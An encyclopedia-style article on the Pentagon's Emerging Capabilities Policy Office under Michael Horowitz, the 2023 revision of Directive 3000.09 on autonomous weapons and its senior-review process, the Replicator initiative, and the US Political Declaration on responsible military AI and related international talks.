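# The Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and US policy on military AI and autonomous weapons

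## The office, its director and the rules it inherited

The Emerging Capabilities Policy Office was a small unit in the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which now also uses the name Department of War). It was part of the staff of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, who advises the Secretary of Defense on strategy, alliances and the future shape of the armed forces. Colin Kahl, the under secretary at the time, created the office in late 2021 so that the policy staff could help bring new technology into the forces faster: artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy, hypersonic weapons, directed energy (such as lasers) and biotechnology. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist from the University of Pennsylvania, became its first director in April 2022. The office kept its name for less than two years. Its main products were a rewritten directive on autonomous weapons and, with the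 State Department, a declaration on military AI that the United States offered to other states.

Kahl wanted such an office because the Pentagon's policy side sometimes trailed behind its researchers and buyers, who had long been trying to speed up (Garamone, 2022, *Emerging Capabilities Policy Office to Speed Policy Considerations of New Technologies*). Horowitz reported to Mara Karlin, the assistant secretary for strategy, plans and capabilities. His staff had to work out how a new weapon changes defence strategy, what planning documents should assume about it, and whether it makes a crisis between major powers more dangerous. They also took charge of policy on the extra scrutiny that the Pentagon gives to certain weapons, so the same small staff had to both speed new weapons along and oversee a check on some of them.

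In July 2023 the Pentagon merged the office with another one, Force Development, and put Horowitz in charge of the combined office as a deputy assistant secretary. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2023) dates the announcement to 11 July. Force Development has considerable influence because it handles the policy staff's part in the budget process and in the Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document that directs how the armed services plan their future forces. The merger therefore gave the people who wrote AI policy a say in budget discussions. Horowitz explained the merger at a think-tank event in January 2024, saying that much of his office's work had turned out to be about how the future force could absorb these technologies (CSIS, *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy*, 2024).

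It is hard to judge from outside how much that seat mattered. *Office of Force Development and Emerging Capabilities*, a set of slides by Aiyer, the merged office's principal director, lists "recommending and securing resourcing adjustments" in the President's budget among the office's duties, along with managing AUKUS, the defence partnership with Australia and Britain. The slides establish the office's formal role but don't show whether its staff shifted any large sum towards AI. Horowitz ran the merged office until August 2024, when he returned to his university, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia*.

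The policy office's work overlapped with that of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which also dates from late 2021. At the CSIS event, Horowitz said CDAO was in charge of carrying out AI work across the department, including joining up what the services were building, finding efficiencies and speeding adoption. The policy staff led on what the AI was for, how it served the National Defense Strategy and how it fitted with the rest of the US government. The two worked together on many policy questions. Their roles were less distinct than this description suggests, since Kahl had created the policy office to accelerate adoption too.

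### What Horowitz had written

Horowitz had been writing for more than a decade about how armed forces adopt new weapons when he got the job, and had previously worked on force development at the Pentagon. His book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) uses a theory of "adoption capacity" to explain why some military innovations spread and others do not. According to the theory, whether a state adopts an innovation depends largely on whether it has the money to buy or build it and can make the organisational changes, in recruiting, training and ways of fighting, without which the innovation is not much use.

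Chavez, reviewing *The Diffusion of Military Power* for a US Air Force journal, summarises Horowitz's cases. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require fairly little reorganisation, so much of the limit on their spread was financial. Carrier warfare requires a lot of money and extensive reorganisation, and most countries chose submarines and anti-ship missiles that could threaten a carrier instead of building their own. Suicide bombing needs little money but requires difficult organisational change. Horowitz uses this to explain why al-Qaeda adopted it and long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA never did.

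The theory's main weakness is that organisational flexibility is harder to measure than money. For terrorist groups, Horowitz used age as a proxy for flexibility. Critics writing for H-Diplo | ISSF, a scholarly forum on international security, objected that the management research behind the theory does not support that choice, and that a group's size would be a better proxy. Their dispute concerns one chapter's evidence more than the general idea, but officials still cannot use the theory to measure the Pentagon's flexibility.

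Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied this thinking to AI. He classed AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile. Private companies do much of the inventing, and if military uses stay close to civilian ones, rivals can catch up quickly and moving first brings little benefit. The advantage then goes to the armed forces that make the best use of a technology open to all of them. As a warning, he cited the Royal Navy, which invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it as a base for planes that would spot targets for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used it as a mobile airfield and changed naval war. Horowitz added that early adopters would keep a bigger lead if the most important military uses of AI need specialised defence research.

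In 2024 he told CSIS that the Pentagon's adoption capacity for AI was improving but that there was "more work to do". As evidence he cited a record research budget and a series of new organisations and initiatives. Those are inputs, and under his own theory the more relevant evidence would be whether units had changed how they train and fight.

The other strand of his earlier work dealt with autonomous weapons. He wrote some of it with Paul Scharre, who as a Pentagon official had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, which Horowitz would later revise. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) argued that people mix up three separate things when they call a machine autonomous: how much control a person keeps, how complex the machine is, and what task it performs. A mine and a toaster both work by a simple switch with nobody supervising, so the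 difference in risk comes entirely from the task.

A companion paper, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), examined "meaningful human control", a phrase that some participants in the debate wanted as the standard for all weapons. It identified three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure that the action is lawful; and design, testing and training give them effective control. On their face, these components do not require a person to approve every shot, so the standard allows considerable autonomy. In a later essay, Horowitz addressed the moral questions, including whether anyone can remain accountable for what an autonomous weapon does and whether handing life-and-death decisions to a machine offends human dignity.

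### The rules already in force

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on 21 November 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called it the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The directive has a narrow stated purpose, which is to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. An unintended engagement is a use of force that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to attack. The directive lists causes of these failures including coding errors, jamming, enemy hacking and human error.

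The Pentagon was under pressure both to use more autonomy and to restrict it. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, had urged the department that summer to use autonomy more aggressively. Two days before Carter signed the directive, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published a report against "killer robots". The published report can hardly have prompted the directive, which would have taken longer than two days to write. Even so, Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, read the text at first glance as a flat rejection of the campaigners' call for a ban.

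Insiders thought the directive was more modest than that. Scharre said in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019) that it laid out a process for reviewing weapons and left open the larger question of the Pentagon's policy on human control. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary, said it described the weapons that existed in 2012. For instance, the clause allowing autonomous weapons to use non-lethal force against equipment applied to only one system in the inventory, an air-launched decoy that jams radar.

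The directive's central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". It classifies weapons by who picks the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Homing missiles fall into this category, as did their ancestor, a German torpedo of the Second World War that ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. For some of these weapons, the classification depends as much on how they are used as on how they are built. If a missile locks on only after launch, the operator has to fire it so that the chosen target is the only thing in view when its seeker switches on.

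Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz found one clear operational example, the Israeli Harpy, which flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into any enemy radar it finds. The person who launches it does not know which radar it will hit.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system ("human-supervised" in the 2012 text) lets its operator stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The Aegis system on US warships and the land-based Patriot, which shoot down incoming missiles, can both work this way, and at least 30 countries had or were developing similar systems. Scharre and Horowitz conceded that these engagements happen so fast that the operator may be too late to prevent a wrong shot and able only to prevent the next one.

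The class and the intended use together decide how much approval a weapon needs. Under the Department of Defense text of 2012, three kinds went through the ordinary purchasing process:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons defending crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, so long as they did not select people as targets;
- autonomous weapons using non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

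Any other weapon needed what the Pentagon now calls senior review. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary could waive everything except the legal review. The directive did not ban any autonomous weapon outright. Without renewal, it would expire on 21 November 2022, seven months after Horowitz arrived.

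The office also inherited the five AI Ethical Principles, a newer set of rules that covers all the Pentagon's AI, not only weapons. The Secretary of Defense adopted them on 21 February 2020, and Scharre (2023) reproduces them in *NOTEWORTHY*. "Responsible" means that personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain answerable for the AI they build and use. "Equitable" commits the department to deliberate steps against unintended bias. "Traceable" requires that the relevant people understand the technology and that its methods and data sources be open to audit. "Reliable" requires that a system have well-defined uses and be tested within them throughout its life. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Scharre notes that it was unclear how these principles related to the weapons directive until the directive was rewritten in 2023.

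### "Responsible speed"

The office promotes new weapons and also maintains the checks on them, so it needs to explain how the two jobs fit together. In May 2022, a month after he started, Horowitz told a symposium that the United States "needs to act with responsible speed" (Breaking Defense, *'Responsible speed'*, 2022). According to Inside Defense's report of the same talk, "responsible" meant doing enough safety work and testing, above all for AI. At this stage, he mostly presented responsibility and speed as goals to be balanced. Horowitz said attention to ethics would make the country stronger, but "we just can't let that stop us from being faster."

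At the CSIS event in January 2024, Horowitz went further and argued that safeguards help adoption. A weapon that is unsafe or unpredictable "doesn't work", he said, and nobody would want to field a system that a commander "doesn't have trust and confidence in". Testing and senior review provide that confidence. He also said that clearer rules would help adoption. Before the rewrite, some people inside the Pentagon believed that the directive prohibited autonomous weapons altogether, and a clearer text would show them what they were free to build.

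The evidence for the second route is stronger. In February 2019, C4ISRNET recounts, an Army notice for a targeting system that would "engage targets" three times faster caused trouble because it sounded like a lethal robot. It helped that the Army had a rule to cite, and within eleven days it had added a paragraph stating that the project complied with the directive. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense about the 2023 version thought its clearer procedure made it possible in practice for officials to obtain approval. Horowitz gave reasons for the claim about commanders' trust but no example of a weapon that commanders had refused to use.

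Mike Brown, the outgoing head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, drew the opposite lesson about speed. He told Breaking Defense in 2022 that programme managers should have incentives to move fast rather than to comply and reduce risk. More projects would fail, he said, but the Pentagon would learn from the failures. Horowitz himself called senior review "a huge bureaucratic lift", so the burden is real. But Brown was talking about commercial technology in general, and a failed autonomous weapon may kill the wrong people, which is far more serious than wasting money on a failed software trial. Human Rights Watch (2023), by contrast, called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems, which bear on whether anyone should use a weapon even when there is confidence that it works.

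The strongest objection to the trust argument comes from Horowitz's own research. The argument assumes that commanders trust a weapon roughly as much as it deserves, but people often don't. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a podcast interview, he explained automation bias as users treating an algorithm that is right 80% of the time as if it were right 90% or 95% of the time. He cited air crashes in which pilots believed the autopilot despite other signs of trouble. A study he wrote with Lauren Kahn found that people who knew nothing about AI tended to avoid it, those who knew a little were most likely to over-trust it, and those who knew more judged it better.

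If that is right, commanders may adopt a weapon that is not safe enough, and demand from the field will not produce the missing safeguards. The danger grows as the technology improves, because people find it harder to question an algorithm that is right nine times out of ten than one that is right half the time. A safeguard then has to restrain an eager user, which does slow adoption. Horowitz's remedy is training, education and procedure, which bring trust closer to what a system merits, and he told Texas National Security Review that none of this was "an excuse to go slow". With that remedy, the argument holds only where the training has happened. Senior review cannot replace training, because approval by three officials in Washington does not change how much a tired operator trusts the weapon.

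## The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, approved the new version of Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023. The Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel each directive within ten years, and the 2012 version had passed that deadline two months earlier. The old rules apparently stayed in force because the Department of Defense had removed the expiry date in an administrative amendment in May 2017. Horowitz told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release and that the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*.

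The Pentagon could have met the deadline by renewing the old text. Its announcement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, cited advances in technology and changes in the department and the world as further reasons for the update. Deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, took off only in 2012. CDAO and the AI Ethical Principles did not exist when the old directive was issued. One of the three posts whose holders had to approve a weapon no longer existed, because the Pentagon had split the job of under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics in two in 2018.

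The policy was also misunderstood. Some insiders believed it banned autonomous weapons, while outsiders thought the Pentagon was "maybe building killer robots in the basement", as Horowitz put it to CSIS. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, gave examples of the insiders' mistake in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements for counter-drone weapons, said "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". No rule required a human in the loop, and the directive expressly exempted the kind of defensive weapon he worked on from senior review. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, made a similar error two months later.

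### What the directive leaves alone

The 2023 directive does not ban any weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains as an informed human decision before the use of force. It does not require a "human in the loop", which people usually take to mean a person approving each attack. Horowitz wrote that this omission was intentional.

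Horowitz's example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the Navy has deployed since 1980. If more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator switches the gun to automatic and it picks its own targets. The commander exercises judgment by authorising the gun's use to protect the ship, and the operator exercises judgment by switching it to automatic. Horowitz applies the same reasoning to a future robot aircraft sent to attack enemy bombers. The aircraft would find the bombers and fire, and the commander who authorised the mission would be accountable.

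On this reading, almost any weapon that an informed commander deliberately sends on a mission could meet the standard, so the real limits have to come from testing and senior review. Horowitz expects those to have an effect. He thinks a weapon that attacks ships or aircraft would pass them much more easily than an autonomous tank, which would encounter far more varied situations and targets.

He also explains that the Pentagon rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. This is a little odd coming from him, since the definition he and Scharre offered in 2015 did not require anyone to approve every shot. He seems to object more to how people interpret the phrase than to everything it could mean.

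The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also does not regulate research, prototypes or experiments. It binds only the Pentagon, so it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. Nuclear weapons have a separate policy, which does require a human in the loop.

### What changed from 2012

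| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | "Human operator" | "Operator", with a definition: "a person who operates a platform or weapon system" |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Supervised defence of bases and crewed vehicles | Exempt from senior review, but vehicle defences had to be on board | Also exempt when a network links the weapon to what it protects |
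| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | Needed senior review | Exempt |
| Loss of communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not choose new targets | No such clause |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A definition that excludes types of target |
| Modified weapons | No guidance on repeat approval | New review after a substantial change in algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures |
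| AI | No mention | Must follow the AI Ethical Principles and the Pentagon's 2022 responsible AI strategy |
| Help with the process | None | A working group and a flow chart |

The change of wording on operators has no practical effect, even if it looks alarming, because an operator is still a person. "Sufficient confidence" is a softer requirement than "ensure", as Scharre notes, but it is also more realistic, because no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war. The difficulty is deciding how much confidence is sufficient. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and its glossary now defines minimising failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

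The exemption for uncrewed vehicles loosened the rules more. A supervised weapon defending a crewed ship or a base is exempt only if it is meant to stop sudden or massed attacks. Scharre points out that this condition doesn't apply when the weapon defends an uncrewed vehicle. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". He said a robot carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon for self-defence without senior approval, and could fight enemy tanks if it wandered near them. An operator would still have to supervise the cannon, and it could select only equipment as targets, but tanks usually have people inside.

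Under the 2012 rules, people were close enough to an exempt weapon to shut it down by hand. The 2023 directive lets the supervisor work from far away over a network, and Breaking Defense observed that the weapon may still fire if the network fails. That could save lives when an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the weapon malfunctions, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

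The missing clause on lost communications probably matters less. In the 2012 Department of Defense text, that clause barred drones from choosing new targets once their link failed. Under the 2023 rules, a drone built to choose new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it still needs senior review unless another exemption applies.

Other changes tightened the directive. The geographic limit bars the Pentagon from fielding a weapon that can search for targets anywhere. The rule on modified weapons covers older systems that gain autonomy through new software. Purchasing rules must now require officials to document why a weapon is exempt. Scharre compares this to adding a box to tick, because a programme could previously go through the whole purchasing system without anyone asking whether it was exempt.

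### How the senior review works

The military service, Special Operations Command or defence agency that wants the weapon starts the process. Staff who are unsure whether they need a review can ask the working group, which includes officials from policy, purchasing, research, testing, CDAO, the Joint Staff and the legal offices. The group only gives advice. Requests go to the under secretary for policy, marked for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, so Horowitz's staff were the first point of contact for the whole procedure. According to Scharre, it had not been clear whom to ask under the old directive.

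The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development. For major programmes that stage begins at "Milestone B", the point at which a programme leaves early technology work. The three officials verify that:

- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment in the way they would plan and use the weapon;
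- the weapon will keep its attacks within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator;
- the design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and things that are not targets;
- safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity keep failures to a minimum;
- there are plans for realistic testing, including against an enemy's countermeasures;
- there are plans to follow the AI principles, if the weapon uses AI;
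- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Three officials also review a weapon before it is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research. They now check what has been done rather than what is planned. Developers must have shown that people can use the weapon lawfully and exercise judgment in doing so. They must have tested it under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Safeguards must be in place, along with monitoring for changes in surroundings or data that could cause failures. Operators need adequate training and controls they can easily understand, any AI must comply with the principles, and the lawyers must have finished their full review.

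The 2023 directive has fourteen checks, up from eleven in 2012. Horowitz (2025) calls them a simple checklist built from existing rules, though he had earlier called the review a "huge bureaucratic lift". Both descriptions can be accurate, because most of the work is in gathering evidence twice for three very busy Pentagon officials.

The 2023 directive still exempts from senior review the three groups of weapons exempted in 2012: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defences of bases and crewed vehicles, and non-lethal weapons such as jammers used against equipment. It adds a fourth group, supervised defences of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which, like the other supervised defences, must not select people as targets. It also clarifies that a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no intended autonomous mode.

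The deputy secretary can still waive the review when the military need is urgent. The 2012 directive required the three approving officials to request a waiver together, but now any one of them can. The 2012 directive also did not allow the waiver to cover the legal review, and the new text drops that exception. A separate clause still requires the services to carry out legal reviews of all these weapons, but after a waiver no senior official would have to verify that they had done so.

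### One munition, two classifications

Under the flow chart, a small flying munition with a camera and software that recognises tanks, for example, would go through ordinary purchasing if an earlier review already covers it or if its makers intend it only for semi-autonomous use. Otherwise, it would have to fit one of the other three exemptions or go to the senior officials.

Suppose an operator sees six enemy tanks and launches a self-guided munition at them, which may strike any of the six. The directive's glossary counts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a specific target group. Because the operator chose this group, the munition is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

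If the operator instead sends the munition over a valley to find and destroy any tank of one model, the munition is autonomous. The operator may have good reason to expect such tanks there but has not selected any of them, and under the glossary "a particular model of tank" is not a specific target group. The munition uses lethal force and is not a defensive weapon, so no exemption applies. It needs approval both before formal development and before fielding.

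Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons could use identical hardware. A munition with both settings needs review even if units mostly use the semi-autonomous one, and a commander needs specific approval to use a semi-autonomous munition autonomously. Scharre considers the definition of a target group the most significant clarification in the directive. Without it, a developer could have called "all tanks of this model" a group and avoided the review.

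A supervised ship gun that fires at incoming missiles is also autonomous, but it is exempt because it defends a crewed ship against sudden attack and selects only equipment as targets. It loses the exemption if its makers also intend it to select people, such as gunmen on a pier. The exemption depends on what the weapon selects, not who gets hurt, so the gun can still be exempt if it fires at piloted aircraft.

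### Ukraine and Replicator

The war in Ukraine strengthened the case for autonomy while Horowitz's staff were revising the directive. Both sides jam the radio links on which remotely piloted drones depend. Allen said at the 2024 CSIS event that a drone that loses its link is either useless or autonomous. Horowitz agreed, and in 2025 he wrote that the war had shown that jamming makes AI-enabled weapons necessary. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn 2023) described an almost unprecedented reliance on remotely piloted and uncrewed systems in Ukraine, with increasing autonomy.

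But jamming alone does not justify every kind of autonomy. A drone that keeps homing on a tank after losing contact is still semi-autonomous if its operator picked that tank beforehand. The argument for letting a drone choose its own target is stronger when no operator can see the target before launch. Horowitz has that situation in mind when he writes about fighting in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

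Hicks announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, largely to offset China's advantage in numbers. The Defense Innovation Unit ran it. Horowitz told CSIS that the policy staff checked the chosen systems against the National Defense Strategy, which focuses on China, and helped identify the most important capabilities through their role in budgeting and planning. In January 2024 he said the initiative was on track.

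Replicator missed its target. The Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by the August 2025 deadline, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase, also spoke of "hundreds of drones", with "thousands more on contract", in DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). The Pentagon declined to give figures. For comparison, it later announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems to US Central Command in 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). More than 24,000 of those were counter-drone systems, and over 1,300 were attack drones.

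There is little sign that the directive caused the shortfall. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had told Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon's purchasing system could not meet such a timetable except in very limited circumstances, and some companies found the Pentagon's approach disorganised. Not every Replicator system needed senior review, either. The selections included loitering munitions such as the Switchblade 600 and surveillance drones, and Hicks said Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that people expected the initiative to force decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough for weapons. If it did, the Pentagon made those decisions privately.

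### Reviews that nobody outside can see

A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Allen wrote in 2022 that no organisation in the department had even attempted the review. After the rewrite, officials stopped saying whether any weapon had been reviewed. Horowitz said in summer 2023 that there were "lots of conversations" about different systems but that he could not comment on any of them, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. That August another senior official told the outlet, "We have started that process", but said the details were classified.

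So at least one review had probably begun by August 2023. The Pentagon has not disclosed which weapon was under review or whether the officials approved it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could learn from a list of weapons and their limits. It is harder to see why the Pentagon could not publish how many reviews it had completed or waivers it had granted, since it announced in 2019 that there had been no reviews.

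This secrecy is central to the criticism from Human Rights Watch, which reviewed the new text with Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic. The two groups welcomed the geographic limit and the AI principles but objected that the Pentagon had again failed to define "appropriate" judgment, kept the waiver and done nothing to curb the spread of these weapons. An unnamed Pentagon official answered some of their points at a briefing for campaigners on 30 January 2023. Asked whether any weapon had gone through review under the 2012 rules, the official said staff were constantly discussing which systems might need review, but he could not comment on individual weapons.

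Human Rights Watch also complained that the new text had dropped several references to losing "control" of a weapon. The official replied that the Pentagon had removed them "for technical accuracy", because the word raised questions about how control differed from judgment. The Pentagon had also changed "shall" to "will" throughout, which the official attributed to the department's style guide.

Human Rights Watch also thought the new definition of an "unintended engagement" was too narrow. The old definition covered force "resulting in damage to" unintended targets, while the new one covers force "against" them. A strike that hit its target but wrecked civilian infrastructure nearby might therefore no longer count. The official said the aim had been to broaden the term. The text partly supports the Pentagon, because the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

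More fundamentally, Human Rights Watch wants to ban weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and all autonomous weapons that target people. The directive would allow both kinds if the senior officials approved. Horowitz himself thinks it would be hard to show that an autonomous weapon could tell whether an individual is a combatant. If he is right, a ban on targeting people would barely restrict the Pentagon for now, and the dispute is about whether to allow such weapons as the technology improves. The Pentagon says its officials will judge each weapon on the evidence, but outsiders do not have even a count of the reviews and waivers, so they cannot check this.

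## The declaration on military AI offered to other states

Three weeks after the new directive took effect, the United States offered other governments a set of practices drawn largely from its own. The U.S. State Department released its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) on 16 February 2023 at a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), organised by the Netherlands and South Korea. The Declaration is not legally binding and covers every military use of AI, not only weapons.

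The State Department's arms control bureau published the text, and the department later hosted the first meeting of endorsers. The Pentagon's policy staff helped write the declaration, including Shawn Steene, the senior adviser on autonomous weapons, who later explained it clause by clause with an Army lawyer. Their commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), credits officials in both departments as well as allies, so it is hard to say who wrote which part. The two departments also shared a slogan, "responsible speed", which Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, used at the summit to describe the American approach.

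The Declaration is separate from the summit's "call to action", which 57 governments endorsed, including the United States and China. The organisers had not invited Russia, and Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse it. The call to action committed governments to keep talking and invited them to write national frameworks, while the Declaration went further and listed specific practices. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey in the American Journal of International Law, found that Washington had not announced any endorsers several months after the Declaration's launch.

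### From twelve practices to ten measures

The revised *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* of November 2023 has ten "measures", where the February text had twelve "practices". The revision moved a practice on continued discussion into a list of commitments at the end and removed a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons.

Most of the smaller edits gave governments more room. Under the February text, states were supposed to publish their principles for military AI, but under the November text they only had to adopt and implement them. The February text also called for personnel to exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment", which repeats the central phrase of Directive 3000.09. The November text kept "appropriate care" but deleted the words about human judgment, although a separate measure calls for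 users to have enough training to make "context-informed judgments". One edit gave governments less room. The February introduction required military AI to comply with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), and the November version widened this to all applicable international law.

Nearly all of the ten measures have a close relative in the Pentagon's own rules:

| Measure | What states should do | Closest Pentagon rule |
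|---|---|---|
| A | Have their armed forces adopt and implement the principles | The AI Ethical Principles as a whole |
| B | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep AI use lawful | The law of war programme and the directive's legal reviews |
| C | Have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | The directive's senior review |
| D | Minimise unintended bias | "Equitable" |
| E | Ensure that personnel exercise appropriate care | "Responsible" |
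| F | Make methods, data and documentation open to audit by defence staff | "Traceable" |
| G | Train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias | The directive's training requirement |
| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | "Reliable" |
| I | Test systems throughout their lives and monitor those that keep learning | "Reliable" and the directive's testing rules |
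| J | Build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch a system off | "Governable" |

Steene and Jenks cite the directive's senior review as an example of measure C and trace measure D to the Pentagon's principle on bias. But measure C is much looser than the directive. It does not specify which officials should be involved, how many times they should approve a weapon or what they should check, and it does not define "high-consequence". It also covers only development and deployment, while other measures deal with how forces use a system once they have it.

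The Declaration's scope is wider than the directive's. According to Steene and Jenks, "military AI capabilities" include software for payroll, recruitment and intelligence analysis as well as weapons. This breadth explains why Measure D refers to "unintended" bias, which might otherwise look evasive. An army might deliberately build a preference into promotion software, for example to favour air defence specialists.

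Endorsing states say that they "will" implement the measures, make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" about implementation and continue discussions with each other. No outside body checks whether they do, and Measure F requires only that each state's own defence staff be able to audit its systems.

### Endorsers and summits

Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023. The Pentagon's news service reported 47 later that month (Vergun, in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*), and there were 51 by January 2024. China and Russia were not among them. The November list from the U.S. State Department (2023) includes many NATO allies, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but also Liberia, Libya and Malawi.

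NATO members that endorsed the Declaration were mostly repeating commitments they had already made through the alliance. In October 2021, NATO adopted an AI strategy with principles of responsible use that closely resemble the Pentagon's. Its principle on bias, for instance, is almost the same as measure D of the Declaration.

The declaration had 54 endorsers when they held their first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024. The State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, so some governments attended without having endorsed the text. The endorsers planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The US government had promised a "regular dialogue", but it is unclear whether the groups are still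 active in 2026.

The American record at the REAIM summits gives some reason to doubt it. The United States endorsed the call to action in The Hague and then the "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, which more than 60 countries supported. But neither the United States nor China endorsed "Pathways to Action", the document from the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The Singapore research institute RSIS (2026) noted that this was the first REAIM document that neither country supported, and was unsure whether there would be a fourth summit.

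Only 35 of the 85 countries in A Coruña signed at first. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, still well short of the number in Seoul. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that the document's 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing and training for operators. Governments were to share information about their oversight only "where consistent with national security". Much of this was already in the Declaration that Washington had written three years earlier, so the document's content does not obviously explain the American refusal.

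### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main forum for a possible treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in 2016 they set up a group of government experts. The members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 states can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting that rule.

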